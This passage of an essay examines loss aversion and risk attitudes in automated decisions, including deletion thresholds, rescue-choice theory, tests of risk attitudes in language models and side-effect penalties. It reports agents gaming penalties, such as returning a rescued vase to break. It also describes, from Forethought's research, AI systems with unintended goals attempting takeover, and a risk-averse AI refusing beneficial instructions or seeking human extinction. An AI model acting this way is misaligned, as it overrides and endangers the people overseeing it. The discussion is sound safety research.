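If loss aversion is a mistake, workers retire too early and a bonus for working longer helps to correct this. If it is a preference, those who work longer for the bonus also feel a loss of leisure worth €8,743 each, and the benefit disappears. The best bonus is 20.4% a year under the first assumption and 7.8% under the second. But raising the retirement age helps in both cases. It either discourages people from retiring too early or reduces the loss they feel, because they compare themselves with someone who retires at 66.

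For a storage service, what users expect to keep corresponds to the retirement age. If a service tells users at the start that it erases files after a year, it lowers their reference point, which is an improvement in Reck and Seibold's simplest model whatever the value of π. Taken literally, the model also implies that teaching users to expect nothing would be an improvement. Reck and Seibold note that the simple model similarly implies setting the retirement age as high as possible, and they discuss several limits on this, including whether anyone would believe a very high official age. Users would still lose their photographs, so L should include that loss whatever the service has led them to expect.

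The value of π matters less for the account system than for the pension bonus. With L = 9 and the cost of missing a fraudulent account, M, set at 1, the threshold probability of fraud for deletion is 90% if loss aversion is a mistake. If it is a preference and λ is 1.955, the average from the large meta-analysis, the threshold is 94.6%. The two views disagree only about accounts between those figures. For an account that is 92% likely to be fraudulent, deletion has an expected cost of 0.72 if loss aversion is a mistake and 1.41 if it is a preference, while keeping the account has an expected cost of 0.92. The perfect check described earlier costs 0.25, so it is the best choice on both views, and the company doesn't have to decide between them for this account.

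### Swapping the status quo

Changing the starting state is another way to test whether a rule's caution is justified. Bostrom and Ord define *status quo bias* as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state, and name loss aversion as one source. They cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. About 60% of the first group preferred their own combination of reliability and price, and under 6% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the second group, 58% preferred their own less reliable service, and under 6% chose the more reliable one.

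Bostrom and Ord's *reversal test* applies to anything that can go up or down. Someone who thinks that both raising and lowering it would be bad should explain why its present level happens to be the best. Otherwise there is reason to suspect status quo bias. Their main example is human intelligence, which few people would want to lower but many are reluctant to raise.

The unweighted deletion threshold passes this test easily. A threshold of 90% minimises expected cost when L is 9 and M is 1, so moving it in either direction raises that cost. Defending a threshold of 94.6% requires the further claim that losing an account deserves extra weight. Bostrom and Ord's second version of the test suggests a way to examine that claim. They imagine that a poison lowers everyone's intelligence and that a permanent enhancement exactly offsets it. When the poison later disappears, nobody would want to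 add more of it to keep intelligence at its familiar level. People who accept the resulting higher intelligence should then explain why they would have opposed the same enhancement without the poison.

Suppose, similarly, that a fault deletes a batch of accounts overnight, before any user notices. The company can restore each one this morning at no cost. Restoring an account gives a genuine user back something worth L with probability 1 − p, and reopens a fraudulent account at a cost of M with probability p. If the system takes the deleted state as its reference point, restoration is a possible gain and renewed fraud is a possible loss. It restores the account only if

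(1 − p)L > λpM

With λ = 1.955, the system leaves an account deleted if the probability of fraud is above 82.2%. The day before, it would have deleted the same account only if the probability was above 94.6%. If the probability is between those figures, the system leaves the account as it finds it, so the outcome depends on whether the fault deleted it. Without λ, the threshold is 90% on both days because L is nine times M. The extra caution that loss aversion added before the fault is gone once the account has been deleted.

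A defender of loss aversion can reply that the system has used the wrong reference point. Users who slept through the fault still expect to find their accounts, so failing to restore the accounts would be a loss to them. If the system uses the users' expectations as its reference point, it applies the 94.6% threshold on both days.

But the people whom fraudsters would rob also expect to keep their savings. If M consists of their losses, a system that respects everyone's loss aversion must multiply both L and M by λ. If λ is the same for both groups, it cancels and the threshold returns to 90%. Loss aversion would still raise the threshold if M were mostly a missed gain, such as advertising revenue that fraudulent accounts drive away. When both errors cause losses, as fraud and wrongful deletion do, even a genuine aversion to losses gives no general reason to favour the account holder.

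Bostrom and Ord accept that some preferences for the status quo are reasonable. Changing a system can cost more than the new system is worth, which may be why the United States keeps its customary units of measurement. A change may also be too risky, though they stress that uncertainty is a reason to keep the status quo only if the expected harm from the change is greater than the expected benefit. For the deleted accounts, the value of waiting to learn is a further consideration. If the archive expires tonight, leaving the accounts deleted is irreversible, whereas the company could restore them now and delete the fraudulent ones later. The value of learning is therefore a reason to have the accounts open on both days, whether they started out open or deleted.

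### Choosing for someone else

Automated systems make decisions for other people, so it matters whether humans who do the same are loss averse. *Self–other decision making and loss aversion* (Polman, 2012) reports eight studies in which people were significantly less loss averse when choosing for others than for themselves. The studies covered gambles, choices without risk and social matters such as status, and the pattern held when participants earned rewards for making profitable choices for others.

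*Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (2016) reached a similar result in a large experiment with real payments and a random sample of the Danish population. People took as much risk for others as for themselves when nobody could lose money, but more risk for others when losses were possible. The paper suggests that loss aversion may be a bias driven by emotion, and that the emotion is weaker when the money belongs to someone else.

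The difference may not be robust. An earlier analysis of the Danish data found it using a model that assumed a particular shape of utility function, and tests without that assumption could not rule out equal loss aversion. Research on risk in general is also divided. Vlaev et al. mention four studies from 1964 to 1975 in which people tended to take fewer risks for others than for themselves.

Even a robust difference could be explained in two ways. A person choosing for someone else may be calmer and see the stakes more accurately, in which case the loss aversion they show in their own affairs is a mistake. Or they may care less about a loss that they won't feel. A surgeon who isn't afraid of an operation sees the odds more clearly than the patient, but may give too little thought to the months of recovery. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to explain the stakes to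 the people affected and ask which choice they would have wanted. If they endorsed the bolder choices, a system could safely leave out λ. If they objected, the calm of human deciders would be a poor model for a machine, which doesn't feel losses either.

### Perceived and actual harm

People also overweight small risks and underweight large ones, so a system faces a similar choice between reducing the harm that people perceive and reducing the harm that happens. *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (Heidari, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) studies policies that spread a fixed amount of harm over a population. Each person i has a probability pᵢ of suffering the harm, and the total expected harm is the sum of these probabilities. To get the total perceived harm, Heidari and colleagues first replace each pᵢ with w(pᵢ), the probability as people perceive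 it.

Heidari and colleagues give an example in which exactly one of 100 people must suffer a harm. A policymaker could single out one person, flip a coin between two, or hold a lottery among all 100. The expected harm is 1 in each case. With the 1992 formula for losses, the perceived harm is 1 for the single victim, about 0.91 for the pair and about 4 for the full lottery. (The last figure is rough, since the formula is unreliable for a risk as small as 1%.) They prove more generally that perceived harm is lowest when a few people carry a substantial risk and most carry none.

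They connect this with the American military draft. Men once spent the years from 18 to 26 not knowing whether the army would call them up. A later system put 20-year-olds first and lowered the priority of each older group, which concentrated the risk without changing the number of men drafted.

Heidari and colleagues explain why people may favour such policies but do not recommend them. An automated system that minimises perceived harm can cause more actual harm. Suppose one deletion policy exposes ten genuine users to a 5% risk of wrongful deletion each, and another exposes two to a 50% risk each. The first causes half a wrongful deletion on average and the second causes one. But perceived harm is 1.11 for the first and 0.91 for the second, so the system would choose the second, which wrongly deletes twice as many accounts on average.

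According to Heidari and colleagues, policy experts disagree about whether governments should spend money to calm fears of exaggerated risks. Worried people do suffer, and the young men waiting for the draft had years of real uncertainty. A designer can count that suffering as a separate harm, in proportion to how many people worry and for how long. Most users don't know their risk of wrongful deletion, so for them this harm may be close to zero, even though the wrongful deletions would still happen.

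### Risk attitudes in language models

Many new systems use language models to make choices, and a model trained on human writing could pick up human attitudes to risk without anyone intending it. In *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues gave ten models a standard test of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. In the fourth choice, the safer lottery paid $2.00 with a 40% chance and $1.60 otherwise, while the riskier one paid $3.85 with a 40% chance and $0.10 otherwise. The chance of the higher prize rose by ten percentage points with each choice, so someone who maximises expected value takes the safer lottery four times and then switches to the riskier one.

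The researchers asked for 35 trials in each of several contexts. Some prompts told the model to be highly cautious or to love taking risks, and others told it to act as a man, a woman, a finance minister or someone living through a disaster. Most models changed their choices substantially when told to be cautious or adventurous, but DeepSeek-chat took more risk when told to avoid it, and the smaller of two Llama models hardly reacted to most prompts. That Llama model stayed close to the human average, so it would have represented cautious and bold users equally badly.

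The models also differed when they had no instructions about risk. Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and DeepSeek-reasoner were more cautious when told that they were women, a pattern that researchers have also found in people, while Grok-3 may have the opposite tendency. The GPT-5 models mostly maximised expected value and cited this in their explanations, and context had little effect on their choices. Two companies could therefore give the same instructions to different models and get systems with different attitudes to risk.

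Every prize in the test was a gain, so the results cannot show whether any of the models is loss averse. Mazyaki and colleagues summarise more directly relevant work. Jia and colleagues (2024) found that language models show human-like loss aversion and tend to overweight small probabilities. Payne (2025) found that models took more risks when a problem described losses, though the effect differed between military and civilian settings. Song and colleagues (2025) found that models were more risk averse than people in four cities, and that the models' choices differed more from human ones when the prompts were in Chinese than in English.

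These results come from models of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The results still give a designer good reason not to rely on a model's own caution. If a model's decision to delete an account depends on the language of the prompt or on whether the prompt mentions a loss, users' protection depends on details that nobody chose for that purpose. The designer can test for this by presenting the same accounts twice, once as open accounts that the model may delete and once as deleted accounts that it may restore. A safer design uses the model only to estimate the probability of fraud and leaves the decision to a fixed threshold, with L and M written down where others can question them. The wording may still affect the estimate, so the designer should repeat the test on the probabilities.

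## Acting for one person or for many

When a company writes a fixed threshold into its software, it chooses one attitude to risk for every case the system will handle, though a person deciding a single case might reasonably choose another. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) traces this conflict to what she calls the *moral proxy problem*. A machine that can't bear moral responsibility acts on behalf of some human, and it is often unclear which one. It may act for a *low-level agent*, such as its user or the kind of worker it replaces, or for a *high-level agent*, such as a designer or regulator who controls thousands of machines.

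The user and the designer of a machine sometimes want the same thing. For example, owners of self-driving cars might each choose a selfish setting even though all of them would be better off if everyone chose a considerate one, which gives the owners reason to accept a common rule. But Thoma argues that when risk is involved, the user and the designer can reasonably want different choices even if no machine's decision affects another machine's results.

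### One rescue and a hundred rescues

In Thoma's main example, an automated centre can send its only rescue team to one of two accidents. At Accident 1 the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2 it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The expected number saved is 1 at the first accident and 1.5 at the second, so a system that maximises expected lives saved always chooses the second. Thoma thinks that many people would choose the first, even after reflection, and that they would be neither irrational nor immoral. She finds this even clearer if the chance of success at Accident 2 is only 34%, which gives an expected 1.02 lives saved.

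Suppose a designer must set one rule for 100 such choices at once, and the outcomes are independent. Always choosing Accident 1 saves exactly 100 people. Always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average, and saves fewer than 100 only if 33 or fewer attempts succeed. The probability of that is about 0.04%, or one in 2,300. (Thoma says less than 0.5%, which is true but makes the case for the cautious rule look much stronger than it is.) Thoma concludes that always choosing the certain rescue would be unreasonably risk averse.

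In her second example, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. The chance that staying kills fewer than 250 is about 0.14%, slightly above Thoma's upper limit of 0.1%. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is about 0.7%, as she says. The cautious rule is therefore very unlikely to turn out better.

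The argument is weaker when the riskier option has only a small advantage. With a 34% chance of success at Accident 2, a designer who always chose it would have a 46% chance of saving, on average, fewer than one person per attempt over 100 attempts. That chance falls below 1% only after roughly 27,000 attempts. A company that runs a few hundred machines can't assume that its results will average out.

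### A theory that allows risk aversion

Expected value leaves no room for the person who prefers the certain rescue, if every life counts equally. In *Risk and Rationality*, published in 2013, the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory that does. Her *risk-weighted expected utility* starts from the worst outcome, which the decision-maker is sure to get at least, and adds each possible improvement in turn. If the outcomes from worst to best are x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the value of an option is

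x₁ + r(p₂)(x₂ − x₁) + r(p₃)(x₃ − x₂) + …

where p₂ is the probability of getting at least x₂, p₃ the probability of getting at least x₃, and r a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², improvements that are merely possible count for less, and the person is risk averse.

With r(p) = p², the certain rescue in Accident 1 is worth 1 and Accident 2 is worth 0 + 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, so this person chooses Accident 1. The formula resembles the decision weights of prospect theory, but Buchak offers it as an account of reasonable choice. Two people can value every outcome equally and still disagree about whether to secure a moderate outcome or try for a better one.

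The same person prefers the riskier option when enough choices are taken together. Two independent attempts at Accident 2 are worth 1.875 together, less than two certain rescues, but three attempts are worth 3.09, more than three certain rescues, and a hundred are worth about 141.5. Someone with this attitude can therefore agree with both of Thoma's verdicts, preferring the certain rescue in a single case and the riskier rule for a hundred.

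### Samuelson's bet and Rabin's theorem

In 1963, the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept 100 such bets. The bet has the same structure as the rescue case, with $100 in place of each life, because going to Accident 2 either saves two more lives than the certain rescue or one fewer. The chance of losing money over 100 bets is again 0.04%.

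Samuelson showed that the colleague's answers conflict if he maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the series. Suppose he has finished 99 bets. Whatever he has won or lost, he would refuse the last one, so he should prefer a series of 99 to a series of 100. The same reasoning applies to the 99th bet, then the 98th, and so on back to the first, so he should refuse the whole series.

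Buchak's theory avoids the conflict only for someone who commits to the whole series in advance. With r(p) = p², each bet by itself is worth −$25, whatever the person has already won, so someone who decides bet by bet refuses every time. A company that applies Buchak's formula to the total number of lives saved should give its machines the riskier rule. If it instead has each machine apply the formula case by case, the machines will choose the certain rescue 100 times and save 50 fewer people on average.

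*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* uses a similar bet, which pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. The paper suggests that people who refuse one such bet may accept 100, and that automation will make risk aversion less sensible by letting people make many more choices. It gives the long-run average gain as $250 per bet, but the correct figure is $125. A series of 100 bets has about a 6.7% chance of an overall loss, which makes it much riskier than Samuelson's.

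In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin published a theorem that shows a further difficulty with explaining such refusals by expected utility. If the value of each extra dollar falls fast enough to explain why someone refuses small bets at every level of wealth, it falls so fast that they must also refuse very favourable large ones. In Rabin's best-known example, someone who always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount at all.

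A simple utility function shows why. Let the utility of wealth w be

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where a higher α (alpha) means more risk aversion. Economists call this *constant absolute risk aversion*, because the person's willingness to take a given bet doesn't change as they become richer. Someone with this function refuses the $100/$110 bet if α is above about 0.00091. Utility can never exceed 1, however large the prize. Starting from w = 0, an even chance of losing X dollars or winning an unlimited prize therefore has an expected utility of at most 1 − 0.5e^(αX). This is below u(0), which is 0, once X exceeds 0.693/α, or about $763.

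If a designer fitted a utility curve to a user's refusals of small bets and applied it to the loss of a house, the result would be absurdly cautious. Buchak's formula avoids this problem. With r(p) = p² and every dollar worth the same, a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning more than $3,000.

### When one fault decides every case

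Thoma says that her repeated cases are independent. Machines of the same model share software, training data and updates, so their mistakes are often not independent. The single Discord bug described earlier wrongly banned more than 8,000 people. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* also warns that automated systems are often correlated, citing sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-speed trading programs.

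In the extreme case, one shared fault determines whether all 100 rescue attempts succeed or all fail, so always choosing Accident 2 gives an even chance of saving 300 people or nobody. The table shows how many guaranteed rescues each option is worth under three attitudes to risk. The last row applies the utility function from the previous section to lives saved, with α = 0.5.

| Attitude to risk | One attempt (alternative: 1 certain rescue) | 100 independent attempts (alternative: 100) | 100 attempts that succeed or fail together (alternative: 100) |
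|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1.5 | 150 | 150 |
| Buchak's formula, r(p) = p² | 0.75 | 141.5 | 75 |
| Constant absolute risk aversion | 0.98 | 98.3 | 1.4 |

Repeating a decision reduces risk only to the extent that the cases differ, so under Buchak's formula the shared fault brings back the original preference for the certain rescue.

Most real systems fall between the last two columns. If the correlation between any two attempts is 0.1, the standard deviation of the total rises from 15 lives to about 50, so a total of 100 is one standard deviation below the average. Adding more machines can't remove this part of the risk, because the new machines share it. But a possible shared fault doesn't always justify the cautious rule. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a fault that makes every attempt fail, while the expected total stays at 150. The chance of saving fewer than 100 people rises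 from 0.04% to about 5%, yet the riskier rule is still worth 135 under Buchak's formula. The certain rescues become better only when the chance of the fault reaches about 31%.

A shared fault does more harm when its effects can't be reversed. If staff can restore accounts, a bug that deletes 8,000 of them may need only one repair, so the damage can even be easier to fix than if each deletion had a separate cause. If deletion is permanent, finding the bug helps future users but not those whose accounts were deleted.

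Someone who shares Thoma's view of the designer's choice can accept all of this. A user looking at a single decision cannot see that other machines will fail at the same moment. Only the designer can take this correlation into account, so it is a reason to calculate the combined outcomes correctly, not to treat each case as if it were the only one. The designer may still ask why the spread matters if each life counts equally. Sometimes it matters because it adds a harm that the estimate should include. For example, losing 300 people from one village could destroy the village, whereas the same number of deaths across a country would not.

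### Losses that end the process

The argument from repetition also assumes that a bad result in one case leaves the others unaffected. If each decision has a 1% chance of an outcome that ends the process, the chance of reaching that outcome within 100 decisions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After that outcome, there are no further decisions whose good results could make up for it.

Suppose an agent has 100 tasks to do on a firm's only copy of a database. A fast method produces work worth 1 per task, but on each task it has a 1% chance of destroying the database, which makes that task and all later ones worth nothing. A slow method is safe but produces work worth 0.7 per task. For a single task, the fast method has the higher expected value, 0.99 against 0.7. Over 100 tasks, the fast method yields 62.8 on average, because it usually destroys the database before the tasks are finished, while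 the slow method yields 70.

This result doesn't require risk aversion. Each use of the fast method reduces the expected value of all the remaining work by 1%, so when this loss is counted, the slow method is better whenever that work is worth more than 29. The best plan is to use the slow method for the first 65 tasks and the fast one for the last 35, for an average of 74.9. If the firm will still need the database afterwards, and that need is worth 29 or more, the slow method is better to the end. The mistake was to value each task separately, which leaves most of the harm out of L, the loss from a wrong action. A fixed weight on losing the database would be too small early in the job or too large near the end.

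It also matters whether the repeated risk falls on one firm or is spread across many. If an agent performs one task for each of 100 separate firms, each with the same 1% risk, there is still a 63% chance that at least one firm loses its database. But the expected loss is one database, and the other firms can carry on.

### The person who bears the loss

An average can improve while some people lose everything they had at stake. Suppose 100 users each have a financial assistant that makes the $1,000/$750 bet once. The designer sees 100 bets that together gain $12,500 on average, but each user experiences only one bet, and about 50 users lose $750 each.

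The company could pool the results and pay the losers out of the winners' gains. Everyone would then receive $125 on average and have a good reason to accept the bets. Pooling doesn't work for harms that no payment can make up for, such as the loss of a parent's photographs. The total then describes the company's results but does not describe the outcome for the user who lost the photographs.

In the rescue case, however, the individual's point of view supports Thoma's designer. Suppose the team could save one person at each Accident 1 and three at each Accident 2, so that 100 pairs of accidents involve 400 people. Always choosing Accident 1 saves 25% of them, and always choosing Accident 2 saves 37.5% on average. Anyone who doesn't know in advance which accident they will be in has a better chance of survival under the riskier rule. Because each person either lives or dies, even a very risk-averse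 person should want the higher chance. The aversion to risk in the single case is about the number of people saved, and the rescuer may feel it more than the people who need rescue.

This reply fails when people can tell beforehand that they will lose out. Suppose a deletion system wrongly deletes the accounts of 100 out of 100,000 genuine users each year. If everyone faces the same risk, each user's annual risk is 0.1%. If all the errors fall on 1,000 users with unusual habits, their annual risk is 10%, and the low average doesn't help them. Thoma notes that expected utility theory ignores how risks are distributed among people, but she sets this problem aside to focus on attitudes to risk. The two issues are hard to separate in practice when harms are permanent, because someone who has lost an account for good can't benefit from better luck next year.

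### Whom the machine should represent

Thoma does not say that designers should always prevail. Reasonable people differ in how much risk they accept, and she takes seriously the liberal idea that companies and governments shouldn't impose one answer on everyone. On that view, machines should have adjustable risk settings. Users are also closer to the outcomes than designers are. The owner of a self-driving car may witness a crash, live with the memory, and feel responsible for a choice they would never have made.

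On the other side, designers determine thousands of outcomes, and Thoma thinks it would be hard for them to ignore this. If they copy users' caution, they will almost certainly cause more deaths in total. She also cites the argument that it seems unfair to blame the few owners whose cars meet a stumbling pedestrian, since this is mostly a matter of luck. A drawback of giving designers control is that it centralises decisions that individuals used to make for themselves.

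A machine can't satisfy both perspectives when they recommend different actions. This is a problem for the common view that users and designers share responsibility, because each can object to answering for a choice that makes sense only from the other's position. In a shorter essay, Thoma allows that the right answer may vary with context. It seems sensible to consider who bears the harm. An assistant that tidies its owner's files can follow the owner's attitude, since the owner loses the files if it goes wrong. A bank's fraud system can harm both customers and fraud victims when it makes mistakes, so no single customer's attitude can settle what it does.

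### Copying the user or offering a menu

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán) bases two designs on its distinction between representatives and tools. A *proxy agent* copies its user's attitude to risk. With an *off-the-shelf tool*, the developer sets or closely limits the attitude to risk, and users choose from several such tools after seeing how each has performed.

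The better design depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. If caution was only the client's way to make money, the client has lost nothing. If the client values not having their savings exposed to such risks, the adviser has wronged them despite the profit. The first view favours a tool with a good record, and the second favours a proxy.

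Clatterbuck and colleagues see considerable advantages in off-the-shelf tools, partly because attitudes to risk are hard to measure. People's answers to hypothetical gambles vary with the method and the amounts involved, and predict their real choices poorly. General self-descriptions, such as whether someone considers themselves a risk-taker, are more reliable but too coarse for fine adjustment. These findings fit the wide variation in estimates of λ, the coefficient of loss aversion. OpenAI funded the research, which favours a design that leaves developers with more control but also argues that they have extensive duties.

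Their model for a menu is the choice of funds in a retirement plan. In one broker's figures for 1970 to 2014, a conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14.0%, and an aggressive one returned 10.0% with a maximum loss of 44.4%. A travel assistant could similarly report how many flights its users missed and how long they waited at airports. An average result would not be enough for agents that can do permanent damage. An assistant that saves each user an hour a week and erases one user's archive a year needs to report both.

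Developers who set an agent's attitude to risk owe its users a duty of care. A developer who releases an agent without testing how it handles risk is negligent, and one who knows that it takes unreasonable risks and releases it anyway is reckless. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore favour limits on what users can choose. They also warn against transferring blame to a human who can't realistically intervene. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, it alerted its supervising driver 0.2 seconds before the impact. Prosecutors charged only the driver. An AI agent that asks for approval too late for the user to understand its plan would shift blame to the user in the same way.

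A developer who doesn't know a user's attitude to risk must still choose a default. Buchak proposes assuming the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. In her example, the driver of a carpool discovers that the rear seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off with broken belts, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if everyone would have preferred to leave at once.

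Clatterbuck and colleagues object that excessive caution harms people too. A client whose adviser avoids every risk loses a chance of higher returns, and Buchak's principle seems to assume that a loss is worse than a missed gain. The objection is sound where the loss and the missed gain are equally lasting. But the carpool passengers can recover from being late and may not recover from a crash, so expected value already supports fixing the belts. It would support the opposite choice if the delay were the permanent harm, as it could be for a passenger on the way to hospital with a stroke.

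### Risk aversion as a safety measure

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a reason for risk aversion that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences about risk. AI systems might turn out to have goals their developers did not intend, and might try to escape human control to pursue them. The paper proposes training AI systems to be risk averse about resources such as money and computing power, so that people could pay a system with the wrong goals to cooperate.

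Suppose such a system has a 50% chance of successfully taking over the world, and would otherwise be left with nothing. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it would cooperate only if offered more than half the universe. If it instead has constant absolute risk aversion with α = 0.01 per dollar, unlimited wealth has a utility of 1, so the attempt has an expected utility of 0.5. If the system thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it $394, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), very slightly more than 0.5. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that payment is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

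Rabin's theorem implies that the system would refuse any 50-50 bet that risked more than about $69, whatever the prize. Rabin used such results to argue that a utility curve can't explain ordinary people's caution. Forethought, however, wants a system that behaves this way, though it grants that the preferences look unwise to humans.

Forethought chose constant absolute risk aversion because of Samuelson's argument. Under other forms of risk aversion, many copies of a system might each refuse a gamble alone but prefer that they all take it, as someone using Buchak's formula does with just three independent rescues. Under constant absolute risk aversion, a system that would reject each of several independent gambles would also reject all of them together.

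The proposal concerns the system's goals for itself, which need not affect how it treats a user's property. Forethought notes that hedge funds pay traders in ways that lead them to take risks with the fund's money even when they are cautious with their own, and suggests doing the same with AI systems. An agent could therefore be safe in Forethought's sense and still delete a client's only records if the expected benefit outweighed the risk.

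If the caution did extend to outcomes in the world, it could cause other problems. Forethought describes a system that aims only to improve human welfare and is risk averse about it. Such a system might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because following it added a tiny risk of a terrible future. The system might even try to cause human extinction, which is irreversible, to rule out something worse. Forethought therefore advises against combining this type of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

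The plan also fails against a system that is nearly certain of success, and it works only if training on small gambles carries over to a gamble for control of the world. Forethought reports that in early experiments the effect carried over substantially but imperfectly. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trained models on twelve written descriptions of a risk-averse character and found that the training also strengthened their preference for immediate rewards, an unwanted side effect. It cautions against using such training as a safety layer until researchers understand how the two are connected. If that preference also applied to harms, it would weaken protection most against permanent ones, as too steep a discount does in the earlier formula for lasting harms.

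## Penalties written into a machine's objective

Designers can write caution into the quantity that a system maximises, instead of training a model to act like a cautious character. Most such work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an *agent* tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and learns which choices bring the highest total. If a robot earns reward only for crossing a room quickly, it will break a vase that stands on the shortest path, because doing so does not reduce its reward. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but nobody can list in advance everything a robot might damage.

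Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, look for a penalty that needs no list. At each step the agent receives

reward − β × d

where d measures how far the current state departs from a baseline, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible acts, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs. With a suitable β, the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs, but the few seconds saved by a shortcut do not outweigh the penalty for the vase.

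### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

Some earlier researchers based the penalty only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state. Any irreversible act then brings the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

*Relative reachability* looks at every state the agent might want to reach. In its simplest version, R(x; y) is the probability that an agent in state x can eventually get to state y if it tries. The penalty is

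d = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(current; s))

Suppose a room holds three vases and nobody can repair a broken one. Each vase is either intact or broken, which gives eight combinations, and the agent can reach all eight while every vase is intact. Once it breaks a vase, it can no longer reach the four combinations in which that vase is intact, so d is 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking a second vase raises d to 0.75, and breaking the third raises it to 0.875.

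Each broken vase adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, the penalty for smashing all of them is only about twice the penalty for smashing one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could correct this. If the average covered only the states in which exactly one vase is intact, every broken vase would add the same amount to the penalty.

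Researchers tested relative reachability in *gridworlds*, small simulated environments made of squares. In one of them, a box blocked the way to the goal. The quickest route pushed the box into a corner, where it could no longer be moved, while a slightly longer route left it movable. Agents with the all-or-nothing penalty pushed it into the corner, because both routes made the exact starting position unreachable. Agents with relative reachability took the longer route.

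The simpler version of the measure penalizes only permanent changes. A second version also penalizes reversible ones, because it gives a state a lower score the longer it takes to reach. If each step multiplies the score by 0.99, a state that is now ten steps further away loses about 10% of its score.

Both versions measure the agent's ability to restore what it changed, rather than the affected person's. Under the simpler version, an agent that deletes a folder incurs no penalty if it can restore it from a backup, even one that the owner could never find. If the agent has no permission to restore files, it incurs the full penalty, even if its operator could undo the deletion.

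### How the baseline decides what counts as damage

An obvious baseline is the world's starting state, but the world also changes without the agent. In another of the gridworlds, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt to a customer, who eats it. Eating it is irreversible, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state is penalized once the customer has eaten. Agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt, although they could have reached their goal just as quickly without touching it. An agent with no penalty left the dish alone most of the time. A file manager with the same baseline would have a reason to stop users from deleting their own files.

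The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But this baseline causes a different problem when the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a belt before it falls off and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so a rescued vase counts as a departure from it, and the agent incurs a penalty at every later step. Agents collected the reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to break. An office assistant that recovered an invoice just before it expired could have the same reason to delete it afterwards.

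The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent incurs the penalty for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and can't remove the penalty by undoing the rescue. The table gives the results for the version of relative reachability that also penalises delay.

| Baseline | Sushi on its way to a customer | Vase to rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes the customer's dish | Vase stays safe |
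| Inaction since the start | Agent leaves the dish alone | Agent rescues the vase, then puts it back |
| Inaction at the latest step | Agent leaves the dish alone | Vase stays safe |

The simpler version, which counts only permanent losses, passes both tests even with the inaction baseline. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so it creates no penalty for the agent to cancel. On these tests, a measure that penalises only irreversible change does better than one that penalises all change.

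Stepwise inaction can miss delayed harm. Putting a vase on a moving belt does no damage at that step, and by the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing. To catch such harm, the agent has to simulate what would follow from its action and from inaction, and compare the two. Inaction can also be a poor baseline. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, so an agent that compares its actions with inaction receives no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee. Krakovna and colleagues say that following the road would be a better baseline, but that such baselines are hard to define for tasks in general.

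### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by the goals an agent could still achieve. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of side goals. Let Qᵢ(a) be the most reward the agent could still earn for side goal i after taking action a. The penalty for the action is

λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|) / (sum of Qᵢ(nothing))

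and the agent subtracts it from the reward for its main task. (Here λ is the strength of the penalty, not the coefficient of loss aversion.) Suppose there are three side goals, and the agent could earn 10 for each if it did nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner reduces one of these to 4. The sum of the changes is 6 and the total is 30, so with λ = 0.67, the paper's usual setting, the push costs 0.134.

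The side goals can be random. Breaking a machine interferes with many possible goals, so it probably interferes with what the designers wanted, even if no side goal matches that. In the tests, as few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects.

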